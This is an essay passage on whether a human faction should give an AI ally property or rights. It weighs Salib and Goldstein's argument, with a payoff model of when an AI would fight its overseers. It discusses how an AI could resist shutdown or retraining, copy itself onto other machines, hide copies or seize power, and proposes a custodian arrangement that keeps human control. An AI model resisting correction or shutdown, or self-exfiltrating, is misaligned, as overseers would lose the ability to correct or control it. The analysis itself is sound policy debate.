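Assets that protect an AI ally from expropriation can also help it resist correction or seize power. Compute abroad keeps the ally running if the faction breaks its word, but also if the faction has a good reason to shut it down. Money that the ally can spend on lawyers, guards or political influence also protects it in both cases.

Whether such assets make peace more likely depends on how much they improve the ally's chances in a fight. Suppose the winner of a fight takes 100 and the loser gets nothing. An ally that receives 15 in peace but has a 20% chance of winning expects 20 from fighting, so it fights. If the assets raise its peaceful share to 50 and its chance of winning to 40%, it expects only 40 from fighting and keeps the peace. But if they raise its chance of winning to 60%, it expects 60 from fighting and still fights, with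 three times its original chance of winning.

Salib and Goldstein's best argument against denying AI systems property is that a capable system could still do harm without it. It could persuade people to help it, gain resources by making promises, or copy itself onto other machines. In their view, withholding rights removes the system's reason to cooperate but leaves much of its power intact. They argue that conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the conflict.

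They concede that the delay could be disastrous. A system might use its property to grow until it no longer feared or needed humans, who would then lose a war they might have won earlier. Their claim that conflict is otherwise practically certain also depends on the payoffs they assumed. If an AI ally had worked with the faction for two years without rights, that would be some evidence against that claim, although the ally might only have been waiting.

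Those who would keep control can best reply that one of the two possible mistakes is easier to correct than the other. If the faction gives a trustworthy ally too little, it loses some of the ally's effort and may treat it unjustly, but it can give more later. If it gives a hostile ally independent compute, it may never get another chance to decide. Salib and Goldstein think that people would unite to withdraw AI rights after a frightening attack. They probably would, but that helps only if they still have the power to do it. This reply is less convincing if denying the ally any security leads it to hide copies.

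On balance, the case for the faction keeping control is stronger for assets that would let the ally act without human consent, while Salib and Goldstein have the better case on income and protection against deletion. The faction could keep the machines and the off switch, while a custodian abroad kept a sealed copy of the weights and paid for projects that the ally valued. If those payments continued while the ally was switched off, the faction could not threaten to end them by shutting it down. The ally would also lose less by accepting correction.

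This would work best for an ally whose goals other people could pursue, such as funding a field of research. An ally that wanted to act for itself would still have a reason to resist. Retraining would be harder to handle than a shutdown, because the trustees would have to decide whether to serve the goals the ally had when it earned the money or the ones the faction had since given it. If they served the new goals, the faction could take back the payment by changing the ally's goals.
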